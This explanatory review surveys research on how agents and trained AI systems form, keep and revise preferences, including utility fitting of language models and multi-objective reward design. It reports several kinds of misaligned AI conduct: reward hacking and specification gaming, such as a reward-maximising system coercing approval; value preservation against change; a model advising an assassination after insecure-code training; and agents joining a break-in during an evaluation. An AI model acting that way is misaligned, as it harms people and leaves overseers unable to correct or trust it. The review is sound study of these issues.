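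Consistency also takes work. Omar would gain nothing by sorting out the cycle in his choices, because he likes all three vehicles equally and never has to choose among them on the same morning. An agent with habits covering 20 options would have 190 pairs to check, which would take more than an hour at the speed of the first round in St Andrews and Bonn. The effort is worthwhile only if the conflicts arise often enough, or do enough harm when they do.

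Gustafsson partly answers this by arguing that an agent can have complete preferences without storing every comparison, as long as it has a method for producing them, just as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. One score for each of the 20 options would be enough. The argument from effort is therefore strongest when an agent's goals have no common unit, because the agent has to find an exchange rate between them before it can score the options.

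Persistence with a chosen goal can look like another inconsistency. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews experiments in which people stick to a goal even when a better one is available. In one, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to keep their goal, and reluctance to waste past effort can't explain this because they hadn't yet put any effort into it.

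Holton and colleagues suggest that this stubbornness helps people in ordinary life, partly by protecting them from passing temptation. Suppose Ines decides in the morning to cook lasagne. That evening she walks past a takeaway, where she would buy a meal if she stopped to compare the two options. If her goal makes her less likely to notice the shop, she goes home and cooks. This gives her some of the benefits of resolute choice without the difficulty Gustafsson raises. She doesn't act against her preference, because she never makes the comparison that would bring it out.

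There is reasonable evidence that people filter information in this way. In an earlier experiment by Holton and others, participants worked towards one goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives kept changing. As they progressed, they paid less attention to news about the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The evidence about temptation itself is thinner. One finding is that people were slower to recognise a word for a temptation, such as "basketball", after experimenters had reminded them of a competing goal, such as studying.

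A filter that hides temptations can also hide real improvements. Say that in 100 evenings, Ines would give in to the takeaway 30 times, and each time end up 4 points worse off by her morning standard. On another 5 evenings, she would find something 10 points better than cooking. If she ignores every alternative to cooking, she avoids losing 120 points but misses out on 50. If better options came up on 15 evenings instead, she would miss out on 150, and she would do better to keep looking around.

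Holton and colleagues describe a compromise in which an agent watches its current goal and reconsiders only when that goal falls below some standard, such as the expected rate of progress. Animals seem to follow a similar rule, leaving a feeding place when it yields less than the average they remember. An agent that does this will drop a failing goal, but may miss a better one while the current goal is going well.

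### Rewriting oneself, with mistakes

An agent that removes an inconsistency is modifying itself, and a bounded agent may do this badly. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect utility maximiser loses nothing by being able to modify itself if it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that this guarantee fails for an agent whose choices are slightly imperfect.

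Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 point at each step, and values a point one step later at 0.9 of a point now. The most it can expect from any moment onwards is 10 points. At the start, its plan falls short of the best possible one by no more than ε, which we can set at 0.1. A loss of 1 point's worth of value at step 23 counts for only 0.9²² of a point at the start, or just under 0.1. The agent may therefore turn itself into one that will lose that much, and still be within its margin of error. The greatest possible loss at step *t*, counted from that step onwards, is

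ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, the limit reaches the whole 10 points by step 45. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent could lose everything it still had to gain by step 6. An equally imperfect agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and stayed within 0.1 of the best choice in every situation, would never do worse than that.

Errors of knowledge don't grow this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the points at each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 from any moment onwards, however long it has been running. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits on the loss from wrong beliefs about the world and from discounting the future too heavily. In each case the agent still does what is best by its slightly mistaken standard, so it never replaces itself with something it considers worse.

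The severity of these worst cases depends on several assumptions. The agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, nobody corrects it, and its goals neither reward nor punish the rewriting itself. Its errors have a fixed maximum size, whereas a real agent might make many small errors and a few large ones. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. In the example, the whole loss is small by the agent's own discounted standard, at most 0.1. But it matters to people who want the system to be working well at step 45 and who added the discounting only to make its calculations manageable.

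The contract between John and David is also a change of this kind, and both gain if they sign exactly the right one. An agent that keeps revising its own preferences has to get each revision nearly right by a standard that still gives weight to the distant future.

### Where the pressure comes from

An agent can lose a lot from a cycle when it keeps facing the same options and someone else can profit from its choices. For example, if a bank's prices for pounds, euros and dollars let other traders profit by exchanging each currency for the next in turn, they would keep doing so until the bank corrected its prices or ran out of money. Nobody in Omar's household profits from his cycle in this way, so it could last for as long as his family keeps the same timetable.

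An agent should face less pressure to remove gaps in its preferences than to remove cycles, because it can avoid being exploited through the gaps by remembering what it has turned down. Wentworth observed that the forces that make systems hard to exploit, such as evolution and competition between firms, don't usually act against path dependence itself. A firm under strong competition may therefore lose its cycles but still make choices that depend on its history. According to the contract argument, the firm has a further reason to fill its gaps, but only if its departments can find a suitable agreement and enforce it.

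Time inconsistency can harm an agent even when nobody else profits from it. Ines has lost something every Monday for years. A loss removes an inconsistency only if the agent traces the loss to it and can act on the discovery, or if agents with the inconsistency fail and others take their place. The student who explains his lapses by deciding that parties are better than he thought doesn't learn that his impatience is causing his losses, so they continue.

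## Do trained AI systems acquire their goals in this way?

Ines never traces her losses to their cause, but a training algorithm does this for an AI system. After each poor reward, the algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine what the system does. The trained system may still not pursue reward consistently, because the algorithm can correct only behaviour that lowers reward during training. Once training is over there is usually no reward, and the system acts on the parameters that training produced.

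### Two goals that earn the same reward

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the course.

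Heading for the coin and heading for the end had earned the same reward on every training course, so more practice on those courses wouldn't have helped, just as another year of results didn't help the factory manager who had never considered theft. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The program was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it used that skill to pursue a goal that had coincided with the intended one only on the training courses.

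In a game this simple, we can find out what the program learned by moving the coin, but it is harder to find out what a large language model has learned. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write code with security holes. The model did so, but it also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before the extra training. The training evidently changed more than the model's coding. It may have given the model a goal, or a habit of answering as a malicious character would, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Goal misgeneralisation is well established in small games, but in large models it is one of several possible explanations for unintended behaviour.

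Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to an employment contract, which can never cover everything that might come up. They conclude that even if AI agents are optimisers, we can't be sure what they are optimising.

### How long to keep updating

In CoinRun the reward was correct but the training courses were too narrow. Often the reward itself contains errors. Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that these errors create a dilemma about how long to keep training. He considers a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does, through two processes. One updates its beliefs about the world, as when someone tells it that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, so that if it tries something new and the reward is high, it comes to want that thing again.

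The program that picks Mara's transport can illustrate the dilemma if we treat its estimates as desires. If the designer stops the updates after the bus breaks down on the first day, the program will always favour the bicycle, which is slower. If she instead lets it keep learning and makes it explore, it will learn that the bus is quicker. But its reward depends on journey times from Mara's phone, which records zero minutes when it is off, so the program will eventually also learn that journeys with the phone off earn the most reward.

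Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called specification gaming. In Byrnes's example, a system that earns reward from human approval kidnaps people's families to force them to approve. He thinks continued training pushes a system towards such behaviour because it makes the system's desires match the reward more closely, including the reward's flaws.

Stopping early makes the system's desires depend on what it happened to learn first. Byrnes considers this a minor danger compared with the ambiguity of what people want an AI to value. Concepts like "human flourishing" are loose bundles of associations. Those associations may conflict in an unfamiliar situation, and a system whose desires no longer update has no further reward to guide it.

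Byrnes doubts that stopping training at the right moment would work, because the system would have to learn the intended goal before the reward's errors. It may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react when they catch it. He is more interested in stopping only some updates. He suggests that people learn compassion in the presence of others, and that the brain pauses this part of its learning when nobody is there, so people don't unlearn compassion when they could harm an absent person unnoticed.

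An AI that understood its own training might also entrench its goals on purpose, by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes has similarly always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Unlike the learner in the hot stove effect, who stays away because of one bad result, the AI would stay away because it expected to like the result too much.

Byrnes is reasoning about a kind of AI that nobody has built. A commenter objected that existing language models already handle somewhat unfamiliar moral questions well, using what they learned from human culture. Byrnes had already answered a similar point in a footnote, saying that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even strange scenarios are not really new to these models.

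### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent existing models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and recorded how often the model picked each event.

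They then looked for utilities that would reproduce those frequencies. In their formula, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For example, give three outcomes average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the best over the middle one 84 per cent of the time, the middle one over the worst 84 per cent of the time, and the best over the worst 98 per cent of the time. If a model's choices form a cycle, no set of averages will fit them. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had kept back.

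In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for Omar's three independent habits. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

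These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the basic result has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using narrower sets of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

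A model can rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o hypothetical choices between $1,000 now and other sums later, and its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. An agent that chose this way would plan to wait for a larger sum and then change its mind, as Ines does. However, GPT-4o was only answering questions, and nobody has watched it carry out such a plan.

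Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model that its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was a competition entry, and that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models compared a piece written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which. They chose the piece written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

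The models were capable of better work, because when asked directly to try hard, they produced pieces that won 76.8 per cent of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected their work. When the prize was a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated prize. So these models have preferences, in the sense that a stable ranking guides their answers when someone asks them to choose, but the experiment found no sign that they pursued the preferred outcomes as goals. Perhaps the models didn't take the competition seriously. The effect of harmful prizes suggests that they did, unless their training had taught them to react to any mention of harm.

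### The same question during a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and embedded the questions in software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. They had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these with answers to the same question asked without a writing task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which was more democratic or had "better vibes". For 77 per cent of the combinations of country and trait, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of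 the settings. In another experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the rates at which the models would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of ten to one could become about 25 to one or four to one.

Larger models were not more consistent here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive, with 15.

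A ranking can change with the task without being inconsistent. The adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' example had a good reason to rank meeting places differently each day, and a video script has to express the user's opinions. But the preferences a model shows when asked bare questions often don't hold in its everyday work. Trhlik and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safety tests done in a single setting.

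Other experiments have found instability even when the task stays the same. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that the cultural values models expressed varied greatly with the format of the question, and that prompting them to represent a particular culture had erratic effects. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate people's preferences numerically in examples about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to reproducing the estimates. However, these were guesses about other people's preferences, so they are weak evidence about the models' own.

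### Order effects, noise and cycles

If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, it may have been nearly indifferent and picked at random, or it may have favoured whichever option came first. An experimenter has to rule out both explanations before concluding that the model's preferences are inconsistent.

She can remove the randomness without asking the question hundreds of times. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate step then draws one of them. If the answer is just "1" or "2", she can read the two probabilities directly. She can detect an effect of order by swapping the options and reading the probabilities again. A model that gives 80 per cent to whichever option comes first will give A 80 per cent when A is first and 20 per cent when it is second.

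Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, which gives 50 per cent here, and interpret the result as indifference. Averaging made their utilities better at predicting new choices, which supports this interpretation. But averaging can produce a ranking that the model never followed, as these invented figures show.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 60% | 60% | 40% |
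| Options swapped | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Average | 52.5% | 52.5% | 55% |

In the original order, the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. With the options swapped, it usually makes the opposite choice for each pair, which is also a cycle. Yet averaging over the two orders ranks A first, B second and C third.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in real models. They asked five widely used models which of two sentences described the worse act. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. They used six groups of sentences of differing severity and treated the two orders of presentation separately, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons.

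In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, in the weak sense that it gave the higher-ranked violation at least half of the probability in every pair. Coin tosses would produce a ranking in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices clearly had some structure. Only eight sets still fitted a ranking when the threshold was raised from half to 90 per cent. The choices in thirteen sets could have come from a mixture of rankings, which is how Regenwetter and colleagues explained apparent cycles in people.

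The rankings also depended heavily on the order of the sentences. Swapping them changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from the bottom in the other. GPT-5.2 did best, as its choices fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and the order made no difference in three of its six groups.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all the groups and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking. The four rankings were almost identical and put physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets.

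The test is strict in that it uses exact probabilities. A preference of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1, so a nearly indifferent model can easily fail. The models also had to answer at once, without the step-by-step reasoning many can now do, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make them more consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies in seven open-weight models. Suppose a model gives each option one fixed score, with independent noise, and chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time. It should then choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time, because A's score exceeds C's by more than it exceeds B's. All seven models broke this rule by more than chance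 allows, even when the wording and order stayed the same. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model draws on several transitive rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of writers who disagreed. For the car dilemmas, they estimate that Gemma 4 31B uses one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five. Kalai and colleagues showed that enough rankings can explain any set of choices, so Chawla and colleagues tested their rankings on comparisons they hadn't used to estimate them. Several rankings often predicted these comparisons better than one. Their estimates near five are less reliable, because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but not five.

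The models were also inconsistent about facts, such as which of two American cities has more people, and conflicting values can't explain that. A model that hasn't learned the answer may compare one pair of cities by how famous they are and another by which state they are in, much as Tversky's students changed criteria between pairs of gambles.

Model size probably explains part of the difference between this result and a rate of cycles below 1 per cent. The models Chawla and colleagues tested have at most 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found more cycles in smaller models. The options being compared probably matter too. A list that ranges from a pet parrot to the rescue of a dying child contains many easy comparisons, while Wasson and colleagues compared wrongs of roughly similar severity.

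### When training fixes a model's values

Outside researchers can question a deployed model, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they can't rerun its training. They learn how values form by studying models trained for that research.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, in preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same question. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions through the last two stages. Fine-tuning brought a model's positions close to those in its examples, and preference optimisation on widely used datasets then barely changed the model's positions.

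This happens because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually express similar values. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same side and one is clearer, learning to favour it teaches the model to write clearly without changing its position. When the researchers made pairs of answers that differed sharply in their values, preference optimisation could override the values learned in fine-tuning. Early values therefore persist in ordinary training mainly because later training doesn't favour different ones.

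Two models that behave alike can still learn differently if their earlier training differed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that had different late pretraining but matched after fine-tuning in instruction-following, refusal rate and capability. The same further training then changed them by different amounts, and reduced their tendency to refuse to different degrees. Testing the models' behaviour before the further training would not have revealed this path dependence.

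A model's existing values might also affect how it responds to attempts to change them. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had been reversed, and larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of strongly held preferences. Mazeika and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the models would resist such changes, but other experiments suggest that models may sometimes act to preserve their values.

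In fine-tuning, researchers choose the examples, so the model's own behaviour doesn't determine what it learns from. Reinforcement learning is closer to the position of Mara or Omar, because the system learns from the results of its own actions. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs showed a version of the hot stove effect. Random price movements sometimes gave a program poor results when it traded aggressively. It then traded cautiously and never learned that those results were bad luck. Once all the programs had done this, they were in effect colluding. Abada and Lambin found that forcing pricing programs to explore brought prices closer to the competitive level. There is evidence that German petrol stations colluded after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, but it doesn't show that the hot stove effect occurred in their programs.

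The trading programs settled on a poor strategy for a fixed goal. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed language model's own early choices gave it conflicting goals and then kept the conflict in place.

Choosing an option makes a person like it more, and Lehr and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted further when the prompt had let the model choose which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues compared this to cognitive dissonance in people.

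A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o was continuing a text that included the essay. An opinion that agrees with the essay is a likely continuation, just as Alice becomes likely to eat the banana once she remembers Bob's request. The wording about free choice may have strengthened the effect because people who choose to argue for something usually believe it, and the model learned from what people write. If so, the shift should vanish in a new conversation without the essay, since a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters. The shift could become permanent if developers later trained the model on its own essays, because its early choices would then be part of the experience that shaped it.

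## How should a learning system's conflicting objectives be specified?

A developer who trains a system has to decide which behaviour to reward and, if the system has several objectives, what should happen when they conflict. Developers usually combine the objectives into a single number. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

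### When one reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that the hypothesis holds, meaning that a reward can represent the goal, if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four are the usual ones for choice under uncertainty: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two options with the same chance of a third never reverses the preference between them) and continuity (nothing is infinitely better than anything else).

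These four already guarantee a reward of sorts. At each step, we could pay the agent the amount by which that step raised the utility of its whole history. But calculating this payment may require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent doesn't have. The fifth condition removes the need for it. If the same step comes before two histories, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. Writing *t* for the step, *h* for what follows it, *r* for the reward and γ for the factor, we then have

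utility of *t* followed by *h* = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × utility of *h*.

Conflicting objectives most obviously threaten completeness. A reward ranks any two options or treats them as equal, so it can't represent someone who neither prefers justice or mercy nor values them equally. Objectives with different discount rates can break the fifth condition, which is why Pitis's agent needed a reward that depended on its history.

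A strict limit on one objective violates independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and we can also show it with a self-driving taxi and invented scores.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | −2 |
| Main road | 4 | 0 |
| Back streets | 0 | 2 |

The taxi must be as fast as possible on average while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Given the motorway and the main road, it has to take the main road. Now suppose roadworks force it into the back streets on half of all days. Taking the motorway on the other days gives an overall average speed of 5 and safety of 0, while taking the main road gives 2 and 1. Both plans are within the limit, so the taxi now prefers the motorway, which violates independence. Continuity also fails. The taxi prefers the main road to the back streets and the back streets to the motorway,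 but no mixture of main road and motorway is exactly as good as the back streets, because even a tiny chance of the motorway breaks the limit.

A weighted sum of the speed and safety scores cannot replace the limit, because no multiplier makes the taxi choose the half-and-half plan over the alternatives. If the designer adds 2.5 times the safety score to the speed score, the motorway and the back streets both score 5. So does every mixture of the two, including the forbidden plan of always taking the motorway. With any smaller multiplier the taxi always takes the motorway, and with any larger one it always takes the back streets.

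In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao single out one objection from Vamplew's group, that even if a single reward can represent the behaviour we want, we may need to know the right trade-offs before we can write down that reward.

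Silver's side can use Bowling and colleagues' theorem to reply on what rewards can express. Rewards made of several numbers can represent more goals than a single number can, but each extra goal violates at least one of the theorem's five conditions. Someone who accepts all five therefore loses nothing by using one number. But the taxi's designer still has to decide how many minutes a given risk is worth. She could let a program infer the trade-off from people's judgements, but the result would then depend on what the judges reward and how the program learns from it.

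### Copies that share the same luck

Brennan and colleagues study an agent with two objectives, completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an office assistant asked for a document can either send it or withhold it. The agent runs as many copies, which all face the same request in each generation, and people reward either sending or withholding. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

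Suppose people reward sending in 80 per cent of generations and withholding in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always sending, since it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy always sends, the population dies out the first time people reward withholding. To see the effect of dividing the copies between sending and withholding, suppose each successful copy leaves two copies in the next generation, and eight out of ten generations reward sending. A population of 1,000 then changes as follows.

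| Share of copies that send | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 6,872 |
| 90% | 4,408 |
| 100% | 0 |

If a share *f* of the copies sends, long-run growth depends on 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*). This is highest where 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), so *f* is 0.8. In general, the fastest-growing population takes each action as often as people reward it. With *f* at 0.8, each copy succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of the time. This mix of actions hedges against a risk the copies share, much as an investor spreads money across assets.

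The result depends on the copies sharing that risk. If people judged each copy separately, 80 per cent of the senders would succeed in every generation, and the population would grow fastest if all the copies sent. If the copies shared their luck in only half of the generations, growth would be fastest if 88 per cent sent. Matching is therefore better suited to a regulator's ruling that affects every copy at once than to separate customers' verdicts.

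Growth is also an odd standard from a user's point of view. A population that matches gives a user the wrong action 32 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one that always sends. The principle looks better when people never reward an action, because matching then means never taking it. It can therefore produce strict rules as well as trade-offs.

### Three ways to settle the conflict

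Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in a simulated environment with 144 situations, which differ in the stakes for the task and for conduct. For the assistant, these are the urgency of the request and the sensitivity of the document. People never reward sending the document if its sensitivity is 2 or higher on their scale. Below 2, they reward sending it more often when the request is urgent and the document isn't very sensitive.

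The task-only policy always sends. It outperforms every other policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. But among people, its population lasts 1.6 generations on average. Brennan and colleagues relate this to a summer 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. They acknowledge that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

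The fixed-weight policy multiplies urgency by one weight and sensitivity by another, and becomes more likely to send as the first product rises relative to the second:

probability of sending = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*₁ × urgency − *w*₂ × sensitivity)).

The best weights for this environment are 2.18 and 2.98. With those weights, the policy treats a document of sensitivity 2.5, which nobody ever wants it to send, like this:

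| Urgency | Probability of sending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 97% |

If the task has any positive weight, urgency can eventually outweigh a document's sensitivity, because the sensitivity is fixed while urgency can keep rising. A larger weight on conduct only raises the urgency needed. If the designer sets the weight on the task to zero, urgency no longer matters, but the policy sends the document at most half the time, even when people almost always want it.

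The learned policy keeps a separate count for each situation. In the simplest version, if people have rewarded sending *k* times out of *n*, it sends with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This probability is 75 per cent after eight rewards in ten cases, and 0.7 per cent after none in 139 cases, however urgent the request. At that point in the simulation, a population following the learned policy would fall to about 61 per cent of the size of an ideal population over 100 generations, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a population using the best fixed weights.

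Brennan and colleagues point out that an agent could compute the learned policy's probabilities from one score for each action, so this advantage doesn't come from keeping two objectives apart. Their result therefore counts against fixed weights, not against scalar reward in general. Fixed weights also do better for about the first 1,260 generations. In a situation it has never met, the simplest learner sends half the time. It could use its experience of similar situations, but the model doesn't include a way for it to learn which situations are similar.

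Unlike most real learners, this one also finds out in every generation which action people rewarded, whatever the copies did, so the hot stove effect can't arise.

### What later training undoes

Suppose the assistant has handled a request 100 times and people always rewarded withholding. Its developer then trains it in a sandbox that always rewards sending. After *n* sandbox rounds, the assistant's probability of sending is (1 + *n*)/(102 + *n*), which reaches one half when *n* is 100. Undoing the habit therefore takes as many rounds as forming it did. The same is true if the sandbox training comes first.

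The first violation comes much sooner than the reversal. If an evaluator checks one copy in each round, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds with people | Sandbox rounds until the habit reverses | Sandbox rounds until a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column grows only with the square root of the first. If the evaluator checks 100 copies per round instead of one, the 37 falls to about 4.

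A learner's habits are easier to reverse if it forgets. Suppose it updates its probability of sending after each round, moving it a tenth of the way towards the latest result, as the program that picked Mara's transport did with its estimates. Seven sandbox rounds are then enough to reverse the habit, however long people spent forming it. Forgetting is useful when people's judgements change, because a learner that never forgets gives a ruling from years ago as much weight as yesterday's. But a forgetful learner keeps its good conduct only if it keeps returning to people who reward it.

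### Rules built in from the start

A designer can also forbid an action outright. Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as a starting belief so strong that no experience can shift it. They calculate the chance that 100 copies survive 139 encounters with a situation in two cases. In the first, the rule against sending is right because people never reward sending, and a single violation ends the whole deployment. In the second, the rule is mistaken because people reward sending 5 per cent of the time, and the deployment ends if no copy sends on one of those occasions.

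| Starting belief | Survival if the rule is right | Survival if the rule is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions equally likely to earn reward | under 0.01% | 92% |
| As if from 10,000 cases against sending | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

None of these designs is safe in both cases. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibitions where the designer is sure of the rule, and learning where she isn't.

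The last column probably makes caution look more harmful than it is, since few developers would scrap an assistant because it once refused a reasonable request. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that refuse a rewarded task can still leave some descendants, always refusing can be the best policy until people reward the task often enough. A learner could then obey a rule strictly while the evidence supported it and still revise it later. Their model also leaves out asking for clarification and deferring to a person, either of which might avoid the dilemma.

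### Small networks under the same pressures

Neural networks don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small networks in the same simulated environment. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. Within each group, some networks trained on their whole history and others only on the latest result.

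Only the predictor with its whole history came close to matching people's frequencies. The reinforcement learners moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but fatal for the population in the model.

The networks then spent about 21 rounds per situation in a sandbox. By the end, the predictor with its whole history broke the strict rules 12 per cent of the time. The predictors without their whole history were breaking them more than 97 per cent of the time within four rounds. The reinforcement learner with its whole history never broke them, even though its training method had done badly by the growth standard. But high stakes affected this network more than they affected the predictor with its whole history. When urgency was twice the highest level in training, the reinforcement learner took the forbidden action 69 per cent of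 the time, compared with 9 per cent for the predictor.

These networks received only two or three numbers as input, which is very different from a language model reading a request. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model but haven't reported running one. They also assume that the agent can't manipulate its evaluators or exploit errors in the reward, so their results don't apply to a system that does either. Even a perfect learner in their model learns only what its judges reward, which may not be good conduct.

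### Priorities, standards and limits

Under a priority ordering, the system compares options by conduct first and considers the task only to break ties. A violation is therefore never justified, however urgent the task. Such an ordering is not continuous, so a single reward cannot always represent it.

The main danger of ranking objectives is that the second may never matter. If a taxi puts safety first and can always reduce its risk slightly by slowing down, it will hardly move. The designer might tell it to ignore small differences in safety, but then its preferences could form a cycle, like those of Tversky's employer, who ignored small differences in intelligence. The designer could instead set a fixed safety standard and have the taxi take the fastest route that meets it. This adds a ranking to Simon's minimum standards and can't produce a cycle, but the taxi will choose a route that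 just meets the standard over a far quicker one that just misses it.

A limit on average safety is looser because it lets the taxi offset a dangerous trip with a safe one. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the risk, since passengers on a dangerous motorway trip get no benefit from the safety of tomorrow's passengers in the back streets.

Developers of language models also write priorities into instructions, for example by ranking a rule of conduct above a user's request. Brennan and colleagues note that such a ranking amounts to a prohibition only if the trained model never takes the forbidden action.

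### Leaving a conflict open

Developers often train a system by showing people two of its attempts and asking which is better. Developers commonly discard the comparison if the person can't decide. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping it. A person can answer that the first attempt is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in some way.

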